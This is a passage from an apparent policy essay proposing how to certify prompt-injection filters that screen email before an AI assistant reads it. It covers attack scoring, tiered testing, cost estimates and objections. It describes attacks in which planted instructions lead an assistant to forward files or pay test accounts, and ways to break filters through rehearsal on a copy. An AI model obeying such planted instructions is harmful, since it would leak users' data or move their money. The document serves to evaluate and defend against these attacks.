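Suppose a filter must resist every attack that scores less than 8. An evaluator finds an attack that takes 3,000 queries, $200 of computing, no inside access and 12 hours of work. It scores 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, so the filter fails. The developer retrains the filter, and the lowest-scoring attack the evaluator can now find takes 40,000 queries, with about the same computing, access and work as before. It scores 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 8, so the filter passes. Dividing the queries among ten accounts would not lower the score, because the score depends on the total number of queries.

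The evaluator also tries an attack rehearsed on a copy of the filter. The rehearsal takes $400 and 12 hours, and the attack then needs only 50 queries to the live system. This also scores 0 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. But if the developer later publishes the filter, everyone has a copy, so inside access scores 0, the total drops to 4, and the filter fails without having changed.

A scale like this therefore rewards secrecy, which many security researchers consider a poor basis for a defence. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much it costs to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware offers no fundamental security. But a filter that costs $5,000 to beat may be good enough to protect a $20 voucher. For more valuable targets, the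 certifier could score inside access as 0.

As in Common Criteria, publishing a working attack lowers its score. An attack scores 0 if anyone can copy its text from a website. Each score therefore needs a date and has to be updated when someone publishes an easier attack.

### One filter at three levels of harm

Suppose a company sells a filter that reads incoming email before an AI assistant does and blocks messages with planted instructions. The design below and its numbers are also illustrative.

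| Decision | Low harm: assistant sorts newsletters | Medium harm: assistant reads and sends a firm's email | High harm: assistant makes payments for a bank's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A colleague from another team | One outside laboratory | Two outside laboratories with different methods, then a public competition |
| Who appoints | Developer | Certifier, by lot | Certifier, by lot |
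| Who pays | Developer | Developer, through the certifier | Developer and banks, through the certifier |
| Access | The filter's code and confidence scores | Also the filter's weights and a copy of the assistant | Also a copy of the payment system |
| Minimum effort | 20 hours and $500 of computing | 200 hours and $5,000 of computing | 400 hours and $20,000 of computing per laboratory |
| Attacks to resist | Scores below 4 | Scores below 8 | Scores below 12, with inside access always 0 |
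| What becomes public | Test plan, version, effort and results | Also the laboratory's report and any abandoned evaluations | Also the certifier's checks and the competition results |
| What triggers a retest | A new version of the filter | A change to the filter or the assistant's model, an easier attack, or one year | The same events, or six months |

An attack counts as a success if the assistant carries out the attacker's action in the test system, such as forwarding a marked file or paying a test account. The evaluator sends each text up to five times, because a real attacker could also resend it, and one success is enough. A program checks the file or the account, so no language model has to judge the result. The report also includes how much ordinary email the filter blocks.

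At the medium and high levels, the laboratory's fee is the same whatever the result. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator, and *Embedded Assessments* would also give evaluators full editorial control over their findings. The random draw removes most of the reward for leniency. The banks share the cost at the high level because in this example they must refund customers after a fraudulent payment, which gives them a reason to want a strict test.

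One laboratory could rely on automated search and the other on people who write attacks by hand, so that the two are less likely to miss the same weaknesses. The certifier reruns every successful attack and a random sample of the failed ones, and also tries some attacks of its own.

A full retest after every small update would be impractical. For small changes, the laboratory could rerun all its saved attacks and spend 20 hours looking for new ones. The new attacks are needed because the developer may have trained the filter on the saved ones. If another company supplies the assistant's model and might change it without notice, the certifier could rerun a few saved attacks every week and order a retest if the results change.

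At $200 an hour, the minimum test would cost $4,500 at the low level, $45,000 at the medium level and $200,000 at the high level. The medium and high figures leave out the certifier's work, and the high figure also leaves out the competition. The high-level test would cost about as much as a Common Criteria evaluation. That is reasonable for a product that moves customers' money, but far too much for a student's research project.

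### Objections

**Few research groups can afford $45,000 to test one paper.** If conferences required outside tests, rich companies could buy credibility that universities could not. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers from poorer countries are already underrepresented among evaluators of AI's social effects, and requiring expensive tests could add a similar imbalance among authors.

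The expensive rules should therefore apply when a company sells or deploys a defence, not when a researcher publishes an idea. At little cost, authors can still write down their test plan in advance, ask a colleague to attack the defence, and state clearly that nobody outside the team has tested it. Nasr and colleagues also ask authors to release their code and make the defence easy for others to try. A conference could test a few randomly chosen papers. Testing five of 100 accepted defences at the medium level would cost about $225,000, and every author would know that their paper might be chosen.

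**Certificates may give buyers false confidence.** A bank that would never let an unprotected assistant make payments might allow it once the assistant has a certified filter. If the filter then fails, the bank will be worse off than if the filter had never been certified. Stating the limits of the test, such as "no attack below 12 points found in 800 hours", would help some buyers. But Patel observes that buyers rarely open the documents behind a certificate, so many would probably still take the certificate to mean "safe".

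This objection is hard to answer with better wording. The design limits the damage by making certificates expire soon and tying each one to a particular use. The certifier could also require the bank to keep a second safeguard, such as asking the customer to confirm large payments, so that one missed email does not lead directly to a loss. The low level should probably have only a published report and no certificate.

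**Many outsiders may do better than one laboratory.** The participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, as a group, outperformed the automated search. A laboratory with three or four evaluators cannot match their variety. Attacks that anyone can join also need no accreditation body, and outsiders can keep trying for years.

For a defence with public code, open attack is probably a better use of limited money than a laboratory evaluation. But if nobody reports a successful attack, the result is hard to interpret, whereas a laboratory must spend the agreed hours and report what it did, even if it finds nothing. A laboratory can also test systems that a bank could never open to the public. Open attack also needs some legal protection. *Embedded Assessments* suggests protecting evaluators who follow agreed methods and stay within the authorised scope. That suits a laboratory with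 a contract better than strangers who want to try methods nobody has agreed to, so the rules of a public competition would need to give broad permission.

Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can yet measure progress reliably on loosely defined problems such as jailbreaks. A certificate based on a disputed measure would give that measure more authority than it deserves. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends phasing in requirements as evaluation methods mature. Certifiers could start with prompt injection against assistants that take actions, where a program can check the outcome, such as whether money was transferred. They could leave jailbreaks until there is better agreement on what counts as harm.
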